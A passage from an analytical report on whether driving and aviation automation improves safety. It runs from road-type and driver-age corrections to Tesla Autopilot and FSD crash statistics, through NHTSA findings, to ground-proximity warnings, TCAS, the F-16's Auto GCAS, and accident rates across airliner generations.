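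$$R = f\,[\,p + k(1-p)\,].$$

Goodall took *p* from MIT's recordings, in which 93 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of manual miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more. He took *k* from a naturalistic driving study of 3,500 Americans, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off motorways as on them. Those drivers did 28 percent of their driving on motorways, and Goodall calculated what Tesla's rates would be with the same mixture:

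$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = R \times \frac{0.28 + 0.72k}{p + k(1-p)}.$$

For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raises the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles were already close to the national mixture. Averaged over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43 to 10 percent. In two of those quarters, the adjusted rate is higher with Autopilot.

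People often quote the 10 percent, but it depends heavily on the kind of crash used to calculate *k*. Goodall used crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, as the closest match to Tesla's definition. His table of crash rates allows the same calculation with other kinds:

| Crashes used for the correction | *k* | Autopilot's crash rate compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
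| No correction | – | 43% lower |
| Airbag deployments only | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| All severe crashes | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All crashes, including minor ones | 3.38 | 30% higher |

Goodall seems to have used too broad a category of crashes. Teslas in manual driving had about 49 crashes per 100 million miles, while the national study found 668 in Goodall's category and 27 airbag crashes over the same distance. Newer cars and older drivers can't explain a difference as large as 668 to 49, so Tesla was probably counting something much closer to airbag crashes.

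However, the national study recorded only about nine airbag crashes, too few for a reliable *k*. Larger datasets suggest that *k* should be above 1. According to figures that Cicchino and Mueller cite, Americans have about three times as many police-reported crashes per mile off interstates as on them, and about 1.7 times as many deaths. With a *k* of 1.7, Autopilot's crash rate would still be about 19 percent lower. Road type therefore probably explains most of the 43 percent, but the remainder could be zero or twice Goodall's estimate.

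The formula also treats all motorway driving as equally risky. Goodall notes that drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the motorway, and that some features don't work in rain or snow. Both would leave the riskier miles to manual driving.

### Correcting for the driver's age

Teslas might also crash less than other cars because of who drives them. Goodall used a survey of 424 owners in which 58 percent were 55 or older and fewer than 1 percent were under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate. Among all licensed drivers in the United States, 34 percent are 55 or older and 12 percent are under 25.

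Goodall multiplied each age group's relative crash rate by its share of drivers and added up the results. He estimated that drivers with the national mix of ages would crash about 11 percent more often than drivers with the ages of Tesla owners. He therefore raised Tesla's rates by 11 percent, which increased the Autopilot rate for early 2021 from 38.6 to about 43.

Goodall had no separate age data for frequent Autopilot users, so this correction applies equally to Autopilot and manual driving. It leaves the 10 percent figure unchanged and affects only comparisons with the public, which Goodall declined to make because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

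### Exponent's review

Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's road correction to the data Tesla had published by May 2023, adjusting the manual rate to cover only motorway driving. They then fitted a line to each series. At the start, the Autopilot rate was 8.38 lower than a manual rate of about 40 (p = 0.027), presumably in crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate stayed flat, while the Autopilot rate fell by about 1 each quarter (p = 0.010).

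The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they depend on the road correction being accurate. If *k* were about 3 instead of 2, the adjusted manual rate would start at roughly 29, and the initial gap would disappear. The later gap would remain, because the Autopilot rate had fallen well below 29 by then.

This widening is the most favourable evidence for Autopilot in Tesla's data. The system may have improved, but drivers may also have begun using it on different roads, and the correction relies on MIT data collected by early 2018. Tesla also changed its categories in 2021, and Goodall warned that the new rates couldn't be compared with the old ones without more explanation. Lennox and colleagues don't discuss the change, though it would matter less if Tesla had recalculated the earlier quarters.

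The review also claims that all statistically significant results in the literature point to a lower crash risk with partial driving automation. This is close to true of the crash studies it covered, but those studies had few significant results. None of GM's Super Cruise results were significant, nor were HLDI's for Nissan. The significant favourable results came from some types of insurance claim for Tesla, BMW and Audi, and from the review's own analysis of Tesla's data.

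The three insurance results compare equipped with unequipped cars, so Tesla's is the only significant result that compares driving with the system on and driving with it off. BMWs with the better AEB had nearly as few claims without lane centring as with it, which is one reason to distrust comparisons between equipped and unequipped cars. Cicchino's slow-road check, which came after the review, gives another.

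The claim also leaves out that Dunn and colleagues found a significantly higher rate of crashes and near-crashes among borrowers with the systems on. Most of those events were near-crashes and the result was fragile, but the review cites the same report for other findings.

All four authors worked for Exponent, a commercial consultancy, which is a reason to check their argument. But its main weakness is visible in their own list of studies, where they count null results from small studies in the system's favour.

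### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is partial driving automation. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Tesla's warning that its features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD Surpasses 12.8 Billion Kilometers Driven, Outperforming Human Drivers in Safety* (2026) gives the full comparison:

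| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla, manual, active safety on | 2.18 million |
| Tesla, manual, no active safety | 0.86 million |
| US average | 0.66 million |

By these figures, FSD is eight times as safe as the average American vehicle. But Tesla calculates the US average from crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away, while it counts its own crashes only when an airbag or other restraint deployed. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that many towed cars haven't been in a crash severe enough to set off an airbag (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They add that federal data on airbag crashes were available, and that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* describes a Reuters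 investigation that found Tesla's statistics inflated by a factor of three, which would reduce the eightfold advantage to less than threefold.

Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most valid, and that comparison does avoid most of these problems. It uses the same crash definition and detection method for both, and Tesla now separates motorways from other roads, which answers part of Goodall's objection. With active safety on in both cases, FSD has 59 percent fewer major collisions per mile, a difference that chance can't explain given 830 collisions.

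Selection could still explain FSD's lower crash rate. In Tesla's own table, Teslas driven manually with active safety had 61 percent fewer major collisions than those without it. PARTS found that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, and that lane keeping assistance prevents only about 5 percent of road departures. Features with effects of that size can't prevent 61 percent of all major collisions, so much of the difference must come from the cars, their drivers or the conditions. If Tesla's method exaggerates the benefit of active safety this much, it may exaggerate the benefit of FSD too.

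The senators also object to Tesla's five-second window. NHTSA's reporting rules count a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds before it, and the agency's 2017 investigation used 15 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting something, Tesla counts the crash as manual. This probably affects few crashes, since most dangers on the road either cause a crash or pass within seconds. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them, but this distorts the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if it happens more often with one than the other.

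Seven workers who label Tesla's training videos told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and one explained that they had all seen it fail. But their job was to look at clips of failures, and they couldn't see how many uneventful miles lay between those failures, so their accounts are weaker evidence about FSD's safety than the headlines suggest.

Tesla has also begun to publish European figures. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reports Tesla's claim of 5.2 times fewer collisions than in manual driving, over 40.4 million miles in five countries. At the North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, so the claim is either imprecise or depends on minor ones. The customer data began in April 2026, according to EVwire, so most of these drivers were still new to the system. Virginia Tech's data on borrowers and owners suggest that their attention may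 decline later.

### What NHTSA found about inattentive drivers

Investigators who study individual crashes can learn whether the driver could have prevented them, which crash rates don't show. In 2017, NHTSA found that the truck Brown hit should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. He did nothing to avoid it. His last recorded action, less than two minutes earlier, was to raise his cruising speed to 74 mph.

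In most of the other Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver had less than three seconds to react. Many involved distraction, excessive speed or confusion about whether Autopilot was on, and drivers typically braked or steered too late. With so little time, an ordinary glance at the touchscreen could cause a crash. NHTSA called distractions longer than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", but concluded that Tesla had dealt with the risk of misuse, and closed the case without finding a defect.

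Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound* describes a later NHTSA investigation, prompted by 11 crashes into emergency vehicles parked at the roadside, often with their lights flashing, that had injured 17 people and killed one. By June 2022, there had been 16 such crashes, and the investigation covered about 830,000 cars. NHTSA wrote in its closing summary that it had examined whether Autopilot makes human error worse by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver’s supervision". In 2017 it had treated inattention mainly as misuse for Tesla to guard against, but now it was asking whether the design contributed to it.

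Such crashes show how partial driving automation can fail, but not how often it prevents a crash. The federal reports don't help much in estimating that. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes in the first batch, but carmakers didn't have to report how many cars they had on the road or how far people drove with the systems on. Tesla may also have known about a larger share of its crashes than other carmakers did, since Ford had no way to learn of some of its own.

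Tesla's reports are also heavily redacted. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation and killed a man. The company's report confirms that driver assistance was on, but the details are withheld. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem. Outsiders often can't tell from these records what the system or the driver did.

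### Data that would settle the question

The senators want NHTSA to require reporting of miles travelled, the number of vehicles, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. With these data, researchers could repeat Goodall's calculation without relying on the mix of roads driven by 25 Teslas around Boston. They would also need to know how many seconds before each crash the system switched off, and how long the driver had been using it, since attention seems to fall with experience. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads would remove most of the remaining differences, but it would not correct for drivers' habit of taking over when traffic gets difficult.

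A randomised trial would avoid that problem too. Tesla can switch features on remotely, so it could offer free FSD to a random selection of owners who don't have it, then count every crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. If the chosen owners used FSD for 30 percent of their driving, weighted by risk, and it halved crashes while on, their overall crash rate would fall by 15 percent. At one major collision every 2.18 million miles, each group would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. Tesla says its owners drive more than 30 billion miles a year manually in the United States, so the two groups together would need less than a tenth of that.

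## Automatic protection against hitting the ground or another aircraft

Tesla's crash rates are hard to interpret partly because drivers choose when to use the automation. Airlines had much less choice about the two best-known cockpit collision warning systems, because regulators required whole fleets to have them by fixed dates. Both are protective automation and intervene only when the aircraft is about to hit something.

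The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) warns a crew that they are too close to the ground. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) directs them to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A system on the F-16 fighter flies the recovery itself.

### A warning system that looked straight down

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they have lost track of where they are or how high. The industry calls this controlled flight into terrain, and it usually happens in cloud or darkness. By the mid-1990s, it had killed more than 9,000 people since commercial jet flights began, according to the FAA and Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator.)

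The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) dates from the early 1970s. Its radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below. A computer combines this height with other flight data and calls out "pull up" if the aircraft is approaching the ground dangerously.

The altimeter's blind spot is the ground ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at speed *v* and height *h* above a valley floor, towards a slope that rises *g* feet for every foot forward. The measured height doesn't change until the aircraft passes over the foot of the slope. The time left before impact is then

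$$t = \frac{h}{vg}.$$

An aircraft flying level at 250 knots (about 420 feet per second), 2,000 feet above the valley, would hit a one-in-four slope 19 seconds after the ground beneath it starts to rise. It would hit a one-in-one slope in less than five seconds, and the computer needs some of that time to detect the rise. The earliest GPWS sometimes gave only five seconds' warning, and on relatively steep slopes it could give none.

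### Fewer terrain crashes after 1975

Late in 1974, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a hill, killing more than 90 people. The FAA then required ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) on all large American jet and turboprop airliners by the end of 1975. According to the training aid, terrain crashes among these airlines fell from eight a year to one every five years, though it also gives one every two years. Both figures amount to a fall of more than 90 percent.

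GPWS was not the only cause of the decline in terrain crashes. Over the same period, the FAA extended its radar coverage and gave controllers an alarm for aircraft that were too low. More runways got approach lights and radio guidance for landing. Terrain crashes had also reached a record high in 1973, so some decline was likely anyway. But chance can't explain a decline this large and lasting.

Regional airlines provide a rough comparison, because they also benefited from the improved radar but didn't have to install GPWS. They lost an average of three aircraft a year to terrain, while the large airlines lost one every other year. However, regional airlines flew different aircraft, often to smaller airports, and the training aid gives no earlier figure for them. Regulators had exempted smaller turboprops because they thought these aircraft could climb away from danger more quickly. FAA's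 *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), a later rule, reports that turboprops had at least as many terrain crashes as jets. In 1992, the FAA extended the GPWS requirement to turboprops with ten or more passenger seats.

By the mid-1990s, less than 5 percent of the world's commercial aircraft lacked GPWS, but they were involved in nearly half of all terrain crashes. Taking those figures as exactly 5 and 50 percent, an aircraft without GPWS was 19 times as likely to crash this way as one with it:

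$$\frac{0.50/0.05}{0.50/0.95} = 19.$$

Older aircraft and poor radar in some regions may account for much of this difference. In Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*, GPWS's chief engineer, Don Bateman, put the risk for large North American and western European jets at one terrain crash in 93 million flights, compared with one in 16 million elsewhere. This sixfold gap between regions is much smaller than a 19-fold one, and he attributed only part of it to warning equipment.

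### Adding a map

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft had GPWS, but the warning came too late. By then, engineers were developing a version that compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn about a mountain before the aircraft is over its slopes. The FAA calls this a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), and Honeywell's version is EGPWS. It also displays the terrain to the crew, who may notice the danger before any alarm, and it keeps checking the terrain ahead when the aircraft is set up for landing.

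Two studies for the FAA concluded that enhanced ground proximity warning systems (EGPWS) could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the terrain crashes they examined from 1985 to 1995. Such an estimate has to assume that the crew would have responded properly. In 2000, the FAA required terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, with a deadline of March 2005 for existing aircraft.

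*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) reports that no American-registered aircraft with TAWS had crashed into terrain by May 2006. This is weak evidence that TAWS helped large airliners, because their terrain crashes were already rare. But an FAA study covered 44 crashes among corporate and other privately operated turbine aircraft over 11 years, or four a year. At that rate, there would have been between four and five crashes in the 14 months after the deadline, and the chance of none would be about 1 percent. TAWS probably deserves much of the credit, though there were other efforts, such as an international task force that the Flight Safety Foundation set up in 1992 to halve these crashes within five years.

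Later crashes show the limits of TAWS. *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* (Bateman, 2015) describes four between 2010 and 2013. At Smolensk, Russia, the crew continued descending through 18 seconds of warnings. Near Islamabad, the warnings lasted more than a minute. A Russian pilot on a demonstration flight near Jakarta ignored them for 38 seconds and then switched the system off, believing that its map was wrong. At Birmingham, Alabama, the alert came just before impact, and the aircraft lacked a software update that would have triggered the alert slightly earlier. Bateman judged that a proper response would have prevented three of the four crashes.

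Bateman worked for Honeywell, which sells EGPWS, but the recoveries he lists come from official investigations. In 2010, the crew of a Boeing 737 were descending through cloud towards Asahikawa, Japan, when they received two "pull up" warnings. They climbed and passed within 655 feet of a mountain top. Bateman acknowledges that many pilots hesitate to report such incidents, so a count of known recoveries would probably be too low.

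### When pilots stop believing the alarm

The first GPWS gave a "pull up" warning about once every 750 flights. Bateman's figures imply that in 1975, large North American and western European jets crashed into terrain about once every million flights, so there would have been over 1,000 warnings for every such crash. Some warnings were about real dangers that the crew would have escaped anyway, but a pilot who heard one still had good reason to doubt it.

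In a survey soon after the GPWS mandate, 83 percent of pilots were concerned about false or unnecessary alerts. They worried about hitting another aircraft during a compulsory climb, and about ignoring a genuine warning because they no longer trusted the system. By the mid-1990s, improvements had cut "pull up" warnings to about one in 5,000 short-haul flights and one in 7,000 long-haul flights. The FAA and Flight Safety Foundation found no evidence that an unnecessary alert had ever caused an accident, but many crews had crashed after failing to respond properly to genuine ones. The Jakarta pilot's mistake is an extreme example of this.

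Controllers also dismiss alarms. In 2002, a Philippine Airlines Airbus missed a hill on Guam by a few metres after its GPWS warned the crew. Bateman says that the controller's low-altitude alarm had also gone off, and that the controller cancelled it without telling the pilot.

### How TCAS decides when to speak

Congress required TCAS II after a DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. By the end of 1993, every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats in American airspace had to have it. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to determine each aircraft's distance, direction and usually altitude.

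According to the FAA's guide to TCAS, the system measures danger mainly by time rather than distance. It estimates the time until two aircraft are closest, called tau, by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed, the same way time to collision is calculated for cars.

Two jets closing at 900 knots cover the last 8.75 nautical miles in 35 seconds. TCAS also calculates how soon they will be at the same altitude, and alerts the crew only when both times are short or the aircraft are already close. The time limits depend on altitude:

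| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Distance that can trigger a resolution advisory at low closing speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.20 nautical miles |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.55 nautical miles |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.80 nautical miles |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 1.10 nautical miles |

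The last column covers cases where tau is misleading. If one jet overtakes another with a closing speed of only 20 knots, tau doesn't fall to 35 seconds until they are about 0.2 nautical miles apart. A small turn could then bring them together almost at once.

A traffic advisory tells the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory usually tells them to climb or descend. TCAS simulates both options, assuming that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It chooses the option that gives more separation, unless that option crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the alternative gives enough separation. A pilot who begins to climb five seconds into a 35-second warning will gain about 700 feet, and waiting another ten seconds would reduce that gain by 250 feet.

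If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, selects a direction such as climb, and sends a signal that limits the other to descending. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

### What happens if the pilot doesn't comply

Researchers describe the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions expected with TCAS divided by the number expected without it. The FAA's safety studies estimate this ratio to be below 0.1, even counting some near-collisions that TCAS would cause.

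This estimate assumes that pilots respond to advisories as intended. If a crew ignores the advisory and the other aircraft doesn't have TCAS, the ratio for that encounter is 1, because the advisory changes nobody's path. If compliance replaces time in use in the dilution formula, a ratio of 0.1 with full compliance rises to 0.19 when crews respond properly in 90 percent of dangerous encounters and ignore the advisories in the rest, and to 0.55 when they respond properly in only half. These figures are illustrative, but low compliance is a real problem. Before a redesign in the late 1990s, pilots did not follow most of the advisories that told them to reverse an existing climb or descent.

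Compliance may also vary with the danger. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that simulations have typically assumed the same pilot behaviour in every encounter and can therefore underestimate the collision risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. If crews comply nine times out of ten overall but only half the time in the encounters that would end in a collision, the relevant ratio is 0.55.

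Mid-air collisions are too rare for collision records to replace these simulations. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, estimate that jet transport aircraft have one mid-air collision every 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate in 1970. TCAS can't have caused all of that decline, because it came into full-time service only in 1990 and air traffic control was improving too.

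Many unnecessary advisories happen because TCAS has no information about what the other pilot intends. Suppose a jet above 20,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. At that rate it would climb 1,750 feet in 35 seconds, so if the aircraft are also converging horizontally, TCAS may issue an advisory before the jet levels off. At 1,500 feet per minute it would climb only 875 feet in that time, so it would level off before triggering an advisory. American guidance recommends slowing to between 500 and 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet, but most pilots don't. Olszta and Olson (2011) note in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories, especially in situations like this, where they seem unnecessary.

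### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS then gave an instruction to climb, while the 757's gave one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

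Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The two TCAS units had coordinated with each other but not with the controller. Most controllers learn of a resolution advisory only when a pilot reports it, and a pilot who has just received one is busy responding to it.

The FAA now tells crews to follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and to report it as soon as they can. Crews may disregard it if following it would be dangerous, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the conflict is over.

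Engineers also changed TCAS. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but did so poorly when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending. A near-collision in Japan in 2001 had also involved a pilot who manoeuvred against the advisory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates the proposed correction to 2004, after European reports of this weakness. With the corrected logic, TCAS detects when one aircraft isn't complying and can reverse its instruction to the other crew. Before the new version, 7.1, was released, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it in 500,000 simulated encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot response. The standard for version 7.1 came out in 2008, six years after the collision, and Europe has since made that version compulsory.

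Version 7.1 also fixed a badly worded instruction. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots did the opposite. The new instruction is "level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a larger change than necessary, so aircraft depart slightly more often from the path the controller assigned. The FAA accepted these extra departures to make the instruction unmistakable.

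### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Air Force's laboratory reports that terrain crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn cannot respond to an alarm, and a conscious pilot who is disoriented or concentrating on a target may not respond either. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control of the aircraft.

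Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to continuously predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as this predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the recovery.

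A simple calculation shows how late this can be. An aircraft diving at angle *γ* and speed *v* that pulls up at *n* G loses a height of roughly

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g(n-1)}(1-\cos\gamma),$$

where *g* is now the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 500 knots, a 5 G recovery takes about 225 metres, plus whatever the aircraft loses while rolling upright. It is descending at almost 130 metres per second. If the system only warned the pilot and allowed two seconds for a response, it would have to sound about 260 metres higher, which more than doubles the height at which it must intervene.

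Fighter pilots often dive close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interrupt ordinary attacks. Auto GCAS is meant to intervene only when the pilot can no longer recover without it, so it waits until the last moment. Any earlier activation counts as a nuisance, and pilots who found the system a hindrance would have a reason to switch it off.

During development, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. That rate covers only failures to recover the aircraft and doesn't indicate how often the system would intervene unnecessarily in normal service.

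The first save came in 2014, when Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack just before it would have hit the ground, according to Air Force Magazine. By May 2016, the Air Force had fitted the system to more than 600 F-16s and counted four saves. DefenceTalk reports an earlier forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's service life. Four saves in under two years is faster than the forecast implies, but with so few saves, luck could explain much of the difference. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

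To count a save, someone has to judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious but less certain if the pilot was conscious, because an F-16 can pull 9 G. In the example above, a 9 G recovery would take only about 113 metres, so a pilot who reacted within about 0.9 seconds of the automatic trigger might still have recovered. This doubt is small because the system activates only when the aircraft is within a second or so of being unrecoverable. Comparing terrain crashes per flight hour before and after installation would avoid having to judge each case.

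### Warning, instructing and acting

These systems all leave the pilot in charge of ordinary flying, but what he has to do in an emergency differs. After a GPWS warning, he has to believe it and pull up hard enough. TCAS also selects the direction, which neither crew could safely do alone because the right choice depends on what the other crew does. The pilot doesn't have to do anything during an Auto GCAS recovery, but he has to trust the system enough to leave it on.

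A system must intervene early enough for the human to respond and the aircraft to recover. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond to its first instruction, while Auto GCAS allows none because it doesn't rely on a pilot response. Intervening earlier requires predicting further ahead, and more of the predicted dangers would have resolved without intervention. Relying on a human response therefore tends to produce more false alarms, which make the human less likely to respond.

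But a single false alarm can do more harm when the machine acts. An unnecessary GPWS warning usually leads to an unplanned climb. An unnecessary TCAS instruction can disrupt the controller's plan or bring the aircraft closer to a third one, and a pilot who overreacts to it can injure passengers. If Auto GCAS activates unnecessarily, it subjects the pilot to a sudden, unexpected 5 G pull.

An airliner can't recover that violently. It needs more height and time to pull up, so an automatic version for airliners would have to intervene earlier and would lose some of the advantage of acting. The gentler manoeuvres that TCAS asks for are easier to automate. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can already fly them, a capability that EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) covers. (Flight-envelope protection, which stops an airliner's pilot from exceeding safe limits, also acts directly.)

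When pilots do have to respond, they may have had little practice. Some see few resolution advisories in normal flying, so the FAA recommends rehearsing a variety of them in simulators. This lack of practice is a milder form of the problem Bainbridge described, because the crew has to respond to the rare event but doesn't have to watch for it.

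## Accident rates across generations of airliners

Ground proximity warnings and TCAS are each designed to prevent one kind of crash. Aircraft manufacturers claim more broadly that successive generations of automation have made flying as a whole safer. The newest generation of airliners has a fatal accident about once in 25 million flights. But nearly everything else about flying also improved as automation spread.

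### Four generations of jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jet airliners into four generations. Generation 1, which entered service from 1952 and includes the Boeing 707, had dials, gauges and simple autopilots. Generation 2, from 1964, had automatic throttles and more elaborate autopilots. Generation 3, from 1980, replaced the dials with electronic displays and added terrain warnings and a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

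Generation 4 began with the Airbus A320 in 1988. Aircraft in this generation use fly-by-wire, in which computers read the pilot's controls and move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore stop the aircraft from exceeding safe limits, which is called flight-envelope protection.

These are fatal accidents per million flights, averaged over ten years:

| Generation | Ten years ending | All fatal accidents | Flight into terrain | Loss of control |
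|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1981 | 2.45 | – | – |
| 2 | 2008 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most common kind of fatal accident over the past 20 years has been loss of control, for example when an aircraft stalls and the crew can't recover.

Airbus stops calculating a rate once a generation makes fewer than a million flights a year. The first row therefore describes the 1970s, and the second describes the years around 2000. Only the last two rows, for generations 3 and 4, cover the same years and can be compared fairly.

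Other sources confirm that flying has become safer. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which also counts turboprops, reports a fall of 37 percent, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

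### What else changed

Much of the improvement came before the technologies of generations 3 and 4. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data in which the fatal accident rate fell from over 35 per million departures in 1959 to under five in 1969.

Later safety improvements coincided with new cockpits. In the 1980s, airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. Engines became more reliable, and regulation and air traffic control improved. Airbus itself credits regulation, safety culture and training with "a notable part" of the decline in accident rates.

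Replacing generation 3 with generation 4 can't explain all of the 60 percent fall that Boeing reports. Generation 4 has 0.29 times the fatal accident rate of generation 3, and it made 59 percent of flights in 2025. Even if its share had risen from nothing to 59 percent between the two decades, the overall rate would have fallen by only

$$0.59 \times (1 - 0.29) \approx 42\%.$$

The retirement of the last generation 2 jets explains some of the remainder, but flying probably also became safer within each generation.

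The Boeing 737 became much safer without fly-by-wire flight controls. According to Boeing, for every million departures, the first models had 0.87 crashes that both destroyed the aircraft and killed someone. The next series, from the 1980s, had 0.27, and the 737NG, from the late 1990s, had 0.08. Envelope protection did not contribute to this elevenfold fall, though better displays and terrain warnings may have.

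Comparing generations in the same years removes the effect of improvements that reached the whole industry, but older and newer aircraft may still fly in different places. IATA's five-year averages for jets range from 0.14 accidents per million flights among North Asian airlines to 5.37 among African ones. In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines.

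Suppose flights in some regions are ten times as risky as elsewhere. If generation 3 made 10 percent of its flights there and generation 4 made 2 percent, generation 3's accident rate would be

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.10 \times 10}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 10} \approx 1.6$$

times as high, even if the aircraft were equally safe. Airbus doesn't adjust for region or operator, so the size of this effect is unknown.

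Aircraft age also matters. The three aircraft in Boeing's list of fatal accidents for 2025 were 20, 32 and 34 years old, and all belonged to generation 3. The two oldest were carrying cargo, a common use for older aircraft according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). One of them, an MD-11, crashed after an engine came off its wing during takeoff, a failure that envelope protection can't prevent.

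### How envelope protection works

In a conventional airliner, the pilot's controls set the position of the control surfaces, whereas on an A320 they set how the aircraft should move. Pulling or pushing the sidestick commands a load factor, measured in multiples of gravity (g), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. Computers calculate which surfaces to move and by how much. If the pilot lets go in level flight, the aircraft continues on roughly the same path.

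With all systems working and the flaps up, the computers limit the load factor to 2.5 g and the bank angle to 67 degrees. These two limits are related. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, the load factor is

$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\varphi},$$

which reaches about 2.5 g at 67 degrees. The computers also limit how steeply the nose can point up or down, and they raise it if the aircraft flies too fast.

The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft just below that angle. In a conventional airliner, the pilot would have to pull hard enough to climb steeply but not so hard that the wing stalled.

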